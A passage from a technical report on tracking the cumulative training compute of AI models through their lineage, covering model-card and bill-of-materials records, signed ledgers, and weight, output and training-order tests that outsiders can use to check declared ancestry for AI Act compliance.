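The owner field makes the same ledger useful for legal questions. If one company trained A and another did everything else, the second company used 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or 60% of A's compute. Its individual training steps used 20%, 10% and 23% of the compute behind the model each one started from. The European guidelines don't explain whether successive modifications are added together under the one-third rule. An authority could apply either reading with the ledger, but not with U's total alone.

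### Hugging Face's base-model field

Hugging Face already has part of such a record. Each model can have a model card, a documentation page with a block of structured data at the top. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that the developer can enter the parent's name on the site in this block's base_model field, or a list of names for a merge. A second field records whether the model is an adapter (a small set of added weights), a merge, a quantised version (with weights stored at lower precision) or a fine-tune. If the developer leaves this field empty, the site infers the relationship.

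In this system, B and C would be fine-tunes of A, and M would be a merge of B and C. None of the four relationships describes upcycling. The documentation describes no field for a parent's hash, tokens, FLOP or mixing weights, so a program could follow the links from U back to A but would find no compute figures to add up. The developer could put this information in the card's text, but a person would have to look for it there.

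Horwitz and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of the models on Hugging Face even specify a parent. Some of the rest have no parent because developers trained them from scratch.

Estimates of how many models lack a card disagree. Horwitz and colleagues put the share at over 60% in one passage and over 50% in another, but *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found cards for 67% of 1.86 million models, leaving about a third without one. The higher estimates probably include models whose cards have no useful information about their origins. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) found that at least 36% of over 800,000 models had no card, and the share reached about 60% only when such models were added.

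The same study found that even informative cards often name the original base model instead of the direct parent. It estimated from a manual check of 500 cards that fewer than half of the informative ones name the parent. In the ledger, if U's card named A as its base, a program would skip B, C and M and return 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, 19% too low. The error would be larger for a model with a long history of training between the base and the final version.

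Links to source models also break. Horwitz and colleagues identified 33,870 models listed as sources for other models, and 1,612 of them had since disappeared from the site. One deleted image model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, left 3,038 broken references, and the researchers rebuilt its entry by hand. A record stored separately from the weights would have survived the deletion.

Some of the labels are also wrong. Horwitz and colleagues found models labelled as quantised that weren't, and quantised models without the label. Quantising a model usually involves little or no training, so if a developer labels a fine-tune as quantised, a program may count no training compute for that step.

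Records tend to get worse further down a lineage. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's card is, on average, about twice as long as its successor's, and that about 30% of derived models have cards with wording that suggests software wrote them. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found that even when a dataset came with a complete licence and copyright notice, only 28% of the models trained on it kept the notice. They could link only 39,942 of 152,246 models to an identifiable training dataset, even counting datasets named by an ancestor. An outsider couldn't fill in the change-of-data field for the other three-quarters.

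The gaps may be less serious for models that many people use. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* found that about half of one million Hugging Face models lacked a tag for their main task. Those models averaged 168 downloads, compared with 2,168 for the tagged ones. But Horwitz and colleagues note that many of the most popular models also lack information about their training data or lineage.

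Automatic recording works better than relying on developers to fill in forms. Horwitz and colleagues found that the parents of merged models are often known because a few popular merging tools write them into the model card. Training software could record tokens and FLOP in the same way, since it already has the model and the data. People who release models and people who reuse them also seem to want better records. In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), both groups ranked undocumented base models among the most critical barriers to tracing lineage, and the users wanted developers to be required to name parent models and training dependencies.

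### Bills of materials and signatures

Software companies often keep a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a product. Two standards for these lists, SPDX and CycloneDX, now cover AI models.

SPDX added AI and dataset profiles in version 3.0, released in April 2024. According to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025), the AI profile covers a model's identifiers, architecture, data sources, training configuration and resource use. Most of the fields in a lineage record could fit in it, but not in a form that a program can add up. *SPDX 3.0 AI Package* lists properties for energy consumption and for information about training, both stored as text. SPDX's *hyperparameter* page describes a dictionary for settings such as the learning rate. A developer could add a FLOP figure there, but different developers might use different names or units for it.

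SPDX allows parent links but doesn't require them. Its general hasVariant relationship could connect a parent model to its descendant, but wouldn't indicate whether the descendant came from continued pretraining or pruning. The conformance rules in SPDX's *AI* profile require only two relationships, both about licences. A model's record can therefore meet the profile's own rules without naming a parent or reporting any compute.

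*What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the release candidate updates the AI profile and increases the number of relationship types from 59 to 76. The added types could make it easier to distinguish one operation from another, but SPDX warns that features may change before the final release.

CycloneDX offered less in late 2025. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) found that version 1.6 still centred on software components, with no clear place for structural changes such as quantisation or adapters. A record of U needs a field for such changes to explain why U's active parameter count differs from M's. Developers can extend the standard. The SHA-256 model reference in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, for instance, is part of an extension of CycloneDX 1.5.

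Developers may not supply information even when a standard has a field for it. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models*, used an automatic tool to generate CycloneDX records for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The average record scored 54 out of 100 for completeness. Every record had all the required fields, but these cover basic matters such as the format version and a serial number. The part drawn from model cards was only 20% complete on average. About 39% of the records named a dataset and 25% gave any training settings. Lineage records would probably have similar gaps if parents and FLOP were optional.

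In model signing, the developer hashes the weights and signs the hash with a private cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. A signature on the weights doesn't include the parent model, token count or FLOP figure. If the developer signs the whole ledger entry, including those fields, nobody can alter it unnoticed and the developer can't later deny having made it. A developer can still sign a false entry, so outsiders need separate tests to detect one.

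Creating the signed record during training gives the developer less opportunity to forget a run or leave it out. *AIBoMGen* (2026) reports that most mainstream training platforms put ease of use and flexibility ahead of records that others can verify. It presents a system that generates the record as the model trains. Erfan and colleagues say this record includes datasets, details of the computing environment, hashes and signatures.

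European rules call for less detail about ancestors. The EU's code of practice gives providers a way to meet the AI Act's documentation duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider should document its method, assumptions and uncertainties, but the annex on training compute doesn't call for hashes, a list of parents or a separate figure for each run. If a provider declared 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP for U and described its method, a reader still might not be able to tell whether the total included A's compute once, twice or not at all.

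Casper and colleagues propose an itemised report that comes closer to a full lineage record. For each activity, the developer would describe its purpose, show the calculation, justify any estimate and give the final cost and compute. This would supply the FLOP figures missing from Hugging Face and the bills of materials. But the report lists activities without parent hashes, so a reader couldn't use it to detect an ancestor shared by two branches. Its exemption for open models would also leave out A's compute if another company had released A openly. Adding hashes and parent links, and keeping entries for exempt ancestors, would make it a full lineage record.

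### A parent whose compute is unknown

Suppose another company released A's weights but never published A's training compute. The developer of U can read the parameter count from the weights but has to estimate the number of training tokens. Casper and colleagues would allow reasonable estimates based on context and the market price of compute, much as accountants estimate the fair value of an asset that has no exact price.

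Leaving the field blank is the worst way to handle the gap, because a program may read the blank as zero and report U's total as 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If there is no basis for an estimate, the record should mark the figure as unknown, and the program should report the total as "at least 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP".

Where an estimate is possible, the entry should give low, central and high values. It should also give the evidence, the date, and whether the figure was measured, declared by the owner or estimated by someone else. For example, A's compute might be estimated at 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, give or take a factor of three, which is the margin Epoch AI allows for its "confident" estimates. The range would then be 1.0 × 10^24 to 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding the known steps gives U a total of 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, with a range of 2.8 × 10^24 to 1.08 × 10^25. Errors of 10% in the developer's own runs would widen this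 range by less than 2 × 10^23 at each end, so almost all the uncertainty comes from A.

The top of this range is above the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and the range is much wider than the 30% error the Commission accepts, which would run from about 3.4 × 10^24 to 6.2 × 10^24. The developer therefore has reason to look for better evidence. If A's owner confirmed only that it had used between 8 and 12 trillion tokens, U's range would narrow to between 4.2 × 10^24 and 5.4 × 10^24, well within the accepted margin.

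The estimate should appear only in A's entry. If the teams behind B and C each published a total using their own guess for A, one 2 × 10^24 and the other 4 × 10^24, someone calculating M's total would have no single figure to subtract for the overlap. With one shared entry, correcting the estimate for A also updates every successor's total.

A range can express uncertainty about a number, but it can't clarify what the number covers. For Composer 2, separate entries for Moonshot's two pretraining runs would have made clear what "the base" included, even if each entry were only an estimate.

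### Unreleased ancestors

Developers never release some ancestor models. Horwitz and colleagues point out that public sites hold only a fraction of the world's models. If the developer in the ledger released A and U but kept B, C and M private, outsiders would probably link U directly to A and miss 9 × 10^23 FLOP. If it released only U, they might count only the last run.

Methods that infer lineage from public models don't necessarily fill this gap. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026), for example, assumes the collection it examines contains every model in the tree, with no hidden generations. Hugging Face's base_model field doesn't help either, because it takes the names of models on the site.

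A lineage record can include an unreleased checkpoint without exposing it. The developer publishes the checkpoint's hash, parents and compute. Nobody could feasibly reconstruct the weights from the hash, but an auditor with access to the developer's files could later recalculate it and confirm that the checkpoint matches the entry.

The entry has to identify the exact checkpoint a model was built from, especially when a company shelves one model and builds another from the same base. Suppose pretraining the base took 5 × 10^24 FLOP, post-training the shelved model took another 1 × 10^24, and the company then adds 2 × 10^24 to make a successor. If the successor started from the base, its cumulative compute is 7 × 10^24 FLOP, because the shelved model's post-training belongs to an abandoned branch. If it started from the finished model, the total is 8 × 10^24. The base counts in full either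 way, even though the public had never used a model built on it. If the company announced only that the new model "builds on" the shelved one, readers couldn't tell which total was correct.

Companies may object to publishing this much about private models. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that detailed accounting can create security risks when companies share sensitive information with regulators. A company could publish the hashes, parent links and cumulative total, and give each step's tokens, data changes and compute only to a regulator. Forecasters could not then discount individual runs, but they could still see which models share an ancestor and avoid counting that ancestor's compute twice.

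## Can an outsider check whether a declared lineage is true?

An outsider can often show that two models share weights, and can sometimes work out which came first. Finding out how much compute the ancestor's training used is much harder, because the weights contain no record of it.

Suppose the developer of U, the upcycled model in the ledger, claimed to have trained it from scratch. A match between U and A wouldn't prove that U came from A, because A could descend from U, or both could descend from a third model. Even with proof that A came first, an outsider would need its number of training tokens, as well as its parameter count of 50 billion, to calculate its compute.

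### Comparing the weights

In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) test whether two models started from separate random weights. They call such models independent, even if both trained on the same data or one learned from the other's outputs. This definition suits compute accounting, which doesn't treat a distillation teacher as an ancestor.

The test uses the order of the hidden units, the neurons inside a feed-forward layer. Reordering these units doesn't change what the layer computes, as long as each unit keeps its connections. The units start with random weights, so every order is equally likely, and the usual training methods treat all units alike. Shuffling the units of a finished model therefore produces a copy that the same training process was just as likely to produce. This makes it possible to create many comparison models without any retraining.

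The tester measures how similar the two models' weights are, then shuffles the first model T times and measures again each time. If the models are independent, the original order has no special connection to the second model, and its similarity score could rank anywhere among the shuffled copies. If one model descends from the other, each unit still corresponds to the unit in the same position, and shuffling breaks the match. The p-value is the probability that independent models would give a result at least this extreme:

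p = (m + 1)/(T + 1)

Here m is the number of shuffled copies at least as similar to the second model as the original is. With 99 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01.

To reach much lower values without millions of shuffles, Zhu and colleagues pair each unit in one model with its closest counterpart in the other and compare their positions:

r = 1 − 6Σd²/(h(h² − 1))

The layer has h units, and d is the difference in position between a unit and its counterpart. The correlation r is 1 if every unit pairs with the one in the same position, and close to 0 if the pairing is random. For independent models, r varies around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1/√h.

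Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 hidden units in each feed-forward layer, which makes the standard deviation of r about 0.008. If only 5% of the units still paired with their original positions and the rest paired at random, r would be about 0.05. That is six standard deviations from zero, which independent models would produce about once in a billion tests. The test combines the p-values from all the layers, so it can detect even a faint resemblance if it is present throughout the model.

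Zhu and colleagues tested the method on 21 models with the same 7-billion-parameter architecture, which form 210 pairs. It identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. When they compared Llama 2 with four independently trained models, the p-values ranged from 0.16 to 0.88.

#### Shared designs and a leaked model

A shared architecture doesn't cause false positives in this test, because the shuffled copies have the same architecture. Zhu and colleagues checked this by training two 7-billion-parameter models on the same dataset from different random starts. They applied four versions of the test at four points in training, and one of the 16 p-values was below 0.05, about what chance would produce. The runs reached only 18 billion tokens, but the mathematical guarantee doesn't depend on the length of training.

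The same test on Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, again gave a p-value against Llama 2 70B that was too small to represent. Two other models of the same size, Llama 3.1 70B and Palmyra-Fin-70B, gave p-values of 0.57 and 0.54 against Llama 2. The result is strong evidence that Miqu inherited weights from Llama 2 and didn't merely copy its design.

The test doesn't show how much compute Miqu inherited. To calculate that, an outsider needs the number of tokens Llama 2 was trained on. Meta disclosed 2 trillion, which gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP for the 70-billion-parameter version. Without that disclosure, the compute would have remained unknown despite the same p-value.

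#### Deliberate changes

The guarantee covers only ordinary training. A developer who wants to hide a model's origin can change the weights so that the basic test fails but the model's answers stay the same.

Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a second test for the gated feed-forward layers that many language models use. Each unit in such a layer multiplies two values, each calculated from its own set of weights. The test pairs units in one model with units in the other twice, once using each set of weights, and checks whether the two pairings agree. If the models are related, the pairings should agree even if the units have changed position or the layers differ in size.

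This version has no guaranteed p-value, but in practice its results for 141 independent pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, while every related pair scored close to zero. It also detected a descendant of Llama 2 after the researchers had retrained individual feed-forward layers from scratch. These results are reassuring, but nobody can test every possible way of hiding a model's lineage.

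An older fingerprinting method, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to Zeng and colleagues (2024), multiplies certain weight matrices together and compares the products. Some changes to one matrix cancel out in the product, so they don't alter the fingerprint. Zhu and colleagues found other changes that defeat the method. The method also gives no p-value, so the user must decide how much similarity is suspicious.

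### Parents, siblings and partial copies

A positive result doesn't distinguish a parent from a sibling. TNG's R1T2 Chimera, for example, should test as related to all three of its parents, but also to DeepSeek V3.1, which isn't a parent, because R1T2 and V3.1 both descend from V3. An auditor could confirm that V3's pretraining, which accounts for most of R1T2's roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, belongs in the total, but couldn't tell from the test which later runs to add.

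Comparing individual layers can give more detail. Meta reported that it made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B. Zhu and colleagues compared every pair of feed-forward layers across the two models and identified which of the larger model's 32 blocks had probably supplied the smaller model's 28. Within the first feed-forward layer, the 8,192 surviving units came from all parts of the original 14,336. Such patterns are also a clue to which model came first, because if a developer had stacked a small model to make a large one, each small layer would match two large ones.

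They also found that StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which has a different architecture from Mistral 7B, probably shares Mistral's embedding layer and some of its attention weights. The count-once rule would include all of Mistral's pretraining compute in StripedHyena's total, even though only some of Mistral's weights were kept. A forecaster could use the layer comparison to count only part of that compute.

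This evidence doesn't cover upcycled models. The method should work on them in principle, but a long second stage of training could move the copied experts far from the original layer. Merging fine-tunes of one base is probably less of a problem, because merging relies on the same matching positions that the test measures.

Release dates help establish which model came first, but a developer may finish a model long before releasing it. A hash published on a known date is better evidence, since it proves that the checkpoint existed by then. Methods that reconstruct family trees can also suggest an order, if no private model is missing from the tree.

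### Comparing outputs

Many companies offer access to a model without releasing its weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compare such a model with a suspected parent by giving both the same random prompts and checking how often they produce the same next token. Unrelated models also agree fairly often, so the researchers compare the model with a set of control models too. They infer descent only if the model agrees with the suspected parent significantly more often than with every control.

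If a model agrees with its suspected parent on 40% of prompts and with the closest control on 35%, the strength of the evidence depends on the number of prompts. With 3,000 prompts, the gap is about four times its standard error and is very unlikely to be due to chance. With 300, it is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so the test could not distinguish it from chance.

Nikolić and colleagues tried this on over 600 models from Hugging Face, the largest with 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts, the test found 80% to 90% of the true cases, and 90% to 95% of the parents it identified were correct. When the tester already had a particular parent in mind, almost every positive result was correct.

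These error rates may not carry over to a regulator's work. In the larger of the two collections, 383 of the 531 models were derivatives. If most of the developers under investigation had trained from scratch, a larger share of the positive results would be false accusations. The error rates also depend on the choice of controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, the share of positive results that were correct fell to 55% in one collection and below 10% in the other, which contained more specialised models. A coding model, for instance, needs other coding models as controls, or the ordinary similarity between two coding models will look like descent.

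#### False positives from shared data

*Stemma* (2026), which also tests models through their outputs, treats two models as related only if they are the same model or are linked by derivation. Similar architecture, training or performance isn't enough. That distinction can be hard to draw from outputs alone, because two models trained on the same text may give similar answers.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that independently trained models can be mistaken for related ones. It compares two 1.4-billion-parameter models from Pythia, a family of open research models, that were trained in separate runs on nearly the same data. The two models agreed on about 80% of prompts, while one of them agreed with its own fine-tune on only 77%. The method that Nikolić and colleagues proposed would count the two independent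 models as related, with a p-value of about 10^−5.

The comparison was hard for the method because Kuditipudi and colleagues took the prompts from text that the Pythia models had probably trained on, and none of the controls was another Pythia model. Better controls might have prevented the error, but an investigator can't always find an unrelated model with the same training data. Nikolić and colleagues themselves list shared data as a cause of false positives. They also found that using more prompts made the problem worse, because the test began to detect weaker similarities unrelated to descent.

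Output tests can also wrongly link independent models from the same company. Kuditipudi and colleagues consider versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral 7B independent, but they cite an earlier output test in which the two resembled each other more than version 0.1 resembled any of its fine-tunes. Distillation could also produce a match between a student and its teacher. A match in outputs is therefore a good reason to ask for the weights or training records, but weak grounds for adding an ancestor's compute to a declared total.

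### Traces of the training order

Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid the problem of shared data by looking for traces of the order in which the ancestor was trained on its examples. Developers usually shuffle their data at random before training, and a model tends to assign slightly higher probabilities to text from late in its training. If a suspected descendant also assigns higher probabilities to the ancestor's later examples, it must have inherited something from that run. Another company could train on the same documents, but it would have shuffled them differently.

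The tester gives the suspected model a sample of the ancestor's training text and calculates a score for each example x:

s(x) = log(P(x)/P0(x))

P(x) is the probability that the suspected model assigns to the text, and P0(x) is the probability that an unrelated reference model assigns to it. Dividing by P0 corrects for some texts being easier to predict than others, and it reduces the text needed by about a factor of ten. The tester then checks whether s(x) rises with the text's position in the ancestor's training order. Because the shuffle was random, the p-value is exact regardless of what the data contained.

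The correlations are typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. With 100,000 examples, a correlation of 0.02 is more than six standard deviations from zero.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 models built from Pythia or OLMo, with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters, including some made by averaging the weights of several fine-tunes. The p-value was 10^−8 or lower for all but six. The three weakest results came from small models that fine-tuning had made much worse at predicting ordinary text.

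The traces also survived long continued pretraining, though the test needed more text to find them:

| Model | Further training after the tested data | Text used in the test | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 70,000 steps, about 150 billion tokens | 2.6 million tokens | 2 × 10^−66 |
| OLMo 7B | 544 billion tokens | 64 million tokens | Below 10^−10 |
| OLMo-1.7 7B | 2.3 trillion tokens | 256 million tokens | Below 10^−4 |

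In the Pythia case, the second half of training used as much compute as the first, but the first half's trace was still obvious. However, all three models continued training on much the same kind of data. A parent trained on web text might leave a fainter trace in a successor trained on trillions of tokens of code.

The weight test gave a similar result. Zhu and colleagues easily identified Llemma, a mathematics model, as a descendant of Llama 2, even after 750 billion tokens of additional training. Declaring only that additional training would have understated Llemma's cumulative compute by a factor of 3.7.

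#### Direction and mislabelled records

Training order can also help show which model came first. If A's training order shows up in U but the order of U's later training doesn't show up in A, U probably descends from A. Two siblings would both show the order of their common ancestor's data, but neither would show the order of the other's later training. A tester could also use the last part of A's run on its own to check whether U branched off before or after it. Kuditipudi and colleagues didn't use the test to work out which models descend from which, but this use follows from how the test works.

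The public documentation for pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model researchers commonly use to study how training works, is almost certainly wrong about its training data. According to the documentation, the model trained on a version of the Pythia dataset with duplicates removed. A test against that version's order gave a p-value of 0.91, which is no evidence of a match, while a test against the original dataset's order gave about 10^−60.

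The test's main limitation is that it needs the ancestor's training data in its original order, which few companies publish. The ancestor's developer can run the test privately, but then outsiders have to trust the result. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest releasing part of the order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. Cost is less of an obstacle, since they estimated that a test of 64 million tokens would cost about $180 at OpenAI's May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini. The test can also work when a company's interface returns text without probabilities, because a tester can estimate the probabilities from the model's answers.

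### Checking the declared compute

A very low p-value is strong evidence of descent, but it doesn't measure how much training the successor inherited. An outsider who wants to check the compute needs evidence about the training run.

Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the developer's compute estimate based on parameters and tokens with its estimate based on hardware, and treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of false reporting. An authority could add a third estimate based on energy use. The AI Act already lets the Commission request the necessary documents, so this check would be easy to introduce. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that it can't detect a developer who falsifies all the figures consistently.

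The comparison is also poor at detecting a missing ancestor. If the developer in the earlier 100-billion-parameter example declares only the second run, the parameters, tokens, chip-hours and electricity will all be consistent with 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Every figure is accurate, but the declared total is only one-sixth of the true total. An authority would have to combine this check with a relatedness test, or ask for evidence that the run began from random weights.

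Erben and colleagues also propose estimating compute from a model's test scores, which gives a rough check on the whole lineage. Omitting Nemotron Ultra's parent would stand out, because it changes the total by a factor of more than 100. An omission that changes the total by a factor of six might go unnoticed, since good data or a strong teacher model could also explain the scores.

#### Re-running part of the training

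A stronger check uses a training transcript, in which the developer records the data in order, the training settings and regular checkpoints. A verifier can load one checkpoint, repeat the next stretch of training and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint. The comparison needs some tolerance, because small rounding differences between chips add up. If the developer used more tokens in that stretch than it recorded, the repeated run should fail to reach the next checkpoint.

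The verifier can repeat a random sample of the intervals instead of all of them. If a share f of the intervals are false and the verifier repeats k, the chance of finding at least one false interval is about 1 − (1 − f)^k. If a fifth are false and the verifier repeats ten, the chance is 89%. The 10-billion-parameter model's first run took 6 × 10^23 FLOP. If that run is split into 1,000 equal intervals, repeating ten would take 6 × 10^21 FLOP, or 1% of the original compute.

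The start of the transcript needs a separate check, because a developer could load a hidden parent model, train it further and accurately record everything after that point. Each interval would then pass verification. To rule this out, the verifier has to regenerate the random starting weights from the recorded settings and repeat the first interval.

This kind of check requires access to weights and data that companies usually keep secret, so the verifier would probably be an authority or a trusted third party. Another proposal, by Shavit (2023), would have chips log their activity for regulators to inspect, and track chips through the supply chain. Erben and colleagues judged that such a system could be highly effective against both false and missing declarations, but the technology wasn't available in 2025. The system would also need cooperation from governments, chipmakers, cloud companies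 and AI developers around the world.

### Finding undeclared runs

A developer could also leave a training run out of its records. Cloud companies may be able to help find it because they know which customers rented large numbers of connected chips and for how long. Multiplying the chips' peak speed by the rental time and a typical rate of use gives an upper limit on the customer's training compute. Erben and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could share these figures with regulators and verify the identity of large customers, much as banks do to prevent money laundering.

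A developer can get around this by dividing its training between cloud companies or owning its data centres, and some cloud companies develop models themselves. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so European regulators would need help from other governments. Erben and colleagues suggest starting with a voluntary scheme where developers ask their cloud company for data to support their declarations.

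Regulators could also keep a map of large computing clusters, using public announcements, mandatory reports and records of chip sales. Satellite images and energy use could reveal others, though Erben and colleagues think such intrusive monitoring may be best kept as a last resort.

Checking a lineage requires a lower reporting threshold for clusters than checking a single frontier run does. A US executive order of 2023 required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 FLOP per second. At 40% of peak speed, a cluster of that size performs 10^25 FLOP in about three days. A cluster a tenth that size would take a month, and one a hundredth that size could train the 10-billion-parameter parent in less than three weeks. A map of only the largest clusters would miss many ancestors. It would also miss merges, which take almost no compute but can add another model's entire history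 to the lineage.

Employees may be the best source of evidence in these cases, since they often know which checkpoint a project started from. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. Accidental disclosures can also reveal a model's origin, as when an internal identifier reportedly linked Composer 2 to Kimi K2.5.

### Ancestors from before monitoring

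An ancestor model is hardest to verify if the developer trained it before any monitoring began. Chip logs wouldn't cover it, and the cloud company might have deleted its usage records. Without the original data and checkpoints, nobody can repeat part of the run or test the order of the training data. Later monitoring can show that a new run started from trained weights, and a relatedness test may identify where they came from, but neither shows how many tokens those weights were trained on.

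Suppose the developer trained the 100-billion-parameter parent before monitoring started, using 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the second run of 1.8 × 10^24 has complete logs. An outsider can verify only a sixth of the total from the logs. If the developer claims that the parent used 6 × 10^24, the declared total falls from 1.08 × 10^25 to 7.8 × 10^24, below the AI Act's threshold. An outsider whose estimate could be off by a factor of three couldn't disprove the claim.

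Surviving training data would give an outsider only a limited check on a declared lineage. A tester could use the order of the data to confirm that the parent trained on the examples in the developer's list. But a developer who wants to understate the compute would shorten the list, and every example left on it would still pass the test.

A monitoring scheme could limit the problem by requiring developers to register their existing checkpoints when the scheme starts, with a hash, a compute estimate and any surviving evidence for each. Registration would stop a developer from later presenting a new, unmonitored model as an old one, or changing an old estimate to suit a new declaration, but it wouldn't prove that the original estimates were right.

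The problem should shrink for the largest new models. If training compute keeps growing about fourfold a year, a frontier run three years from now will use about 64 times as much compute as one of today's frontier base models. An error in the old base's figure would then hardly affect the total, even if the developer started the new run from that base. But if someone prunes or briefly fine-tunes the same base, the unverified run will still account for nearly all of the resulting model's compute.
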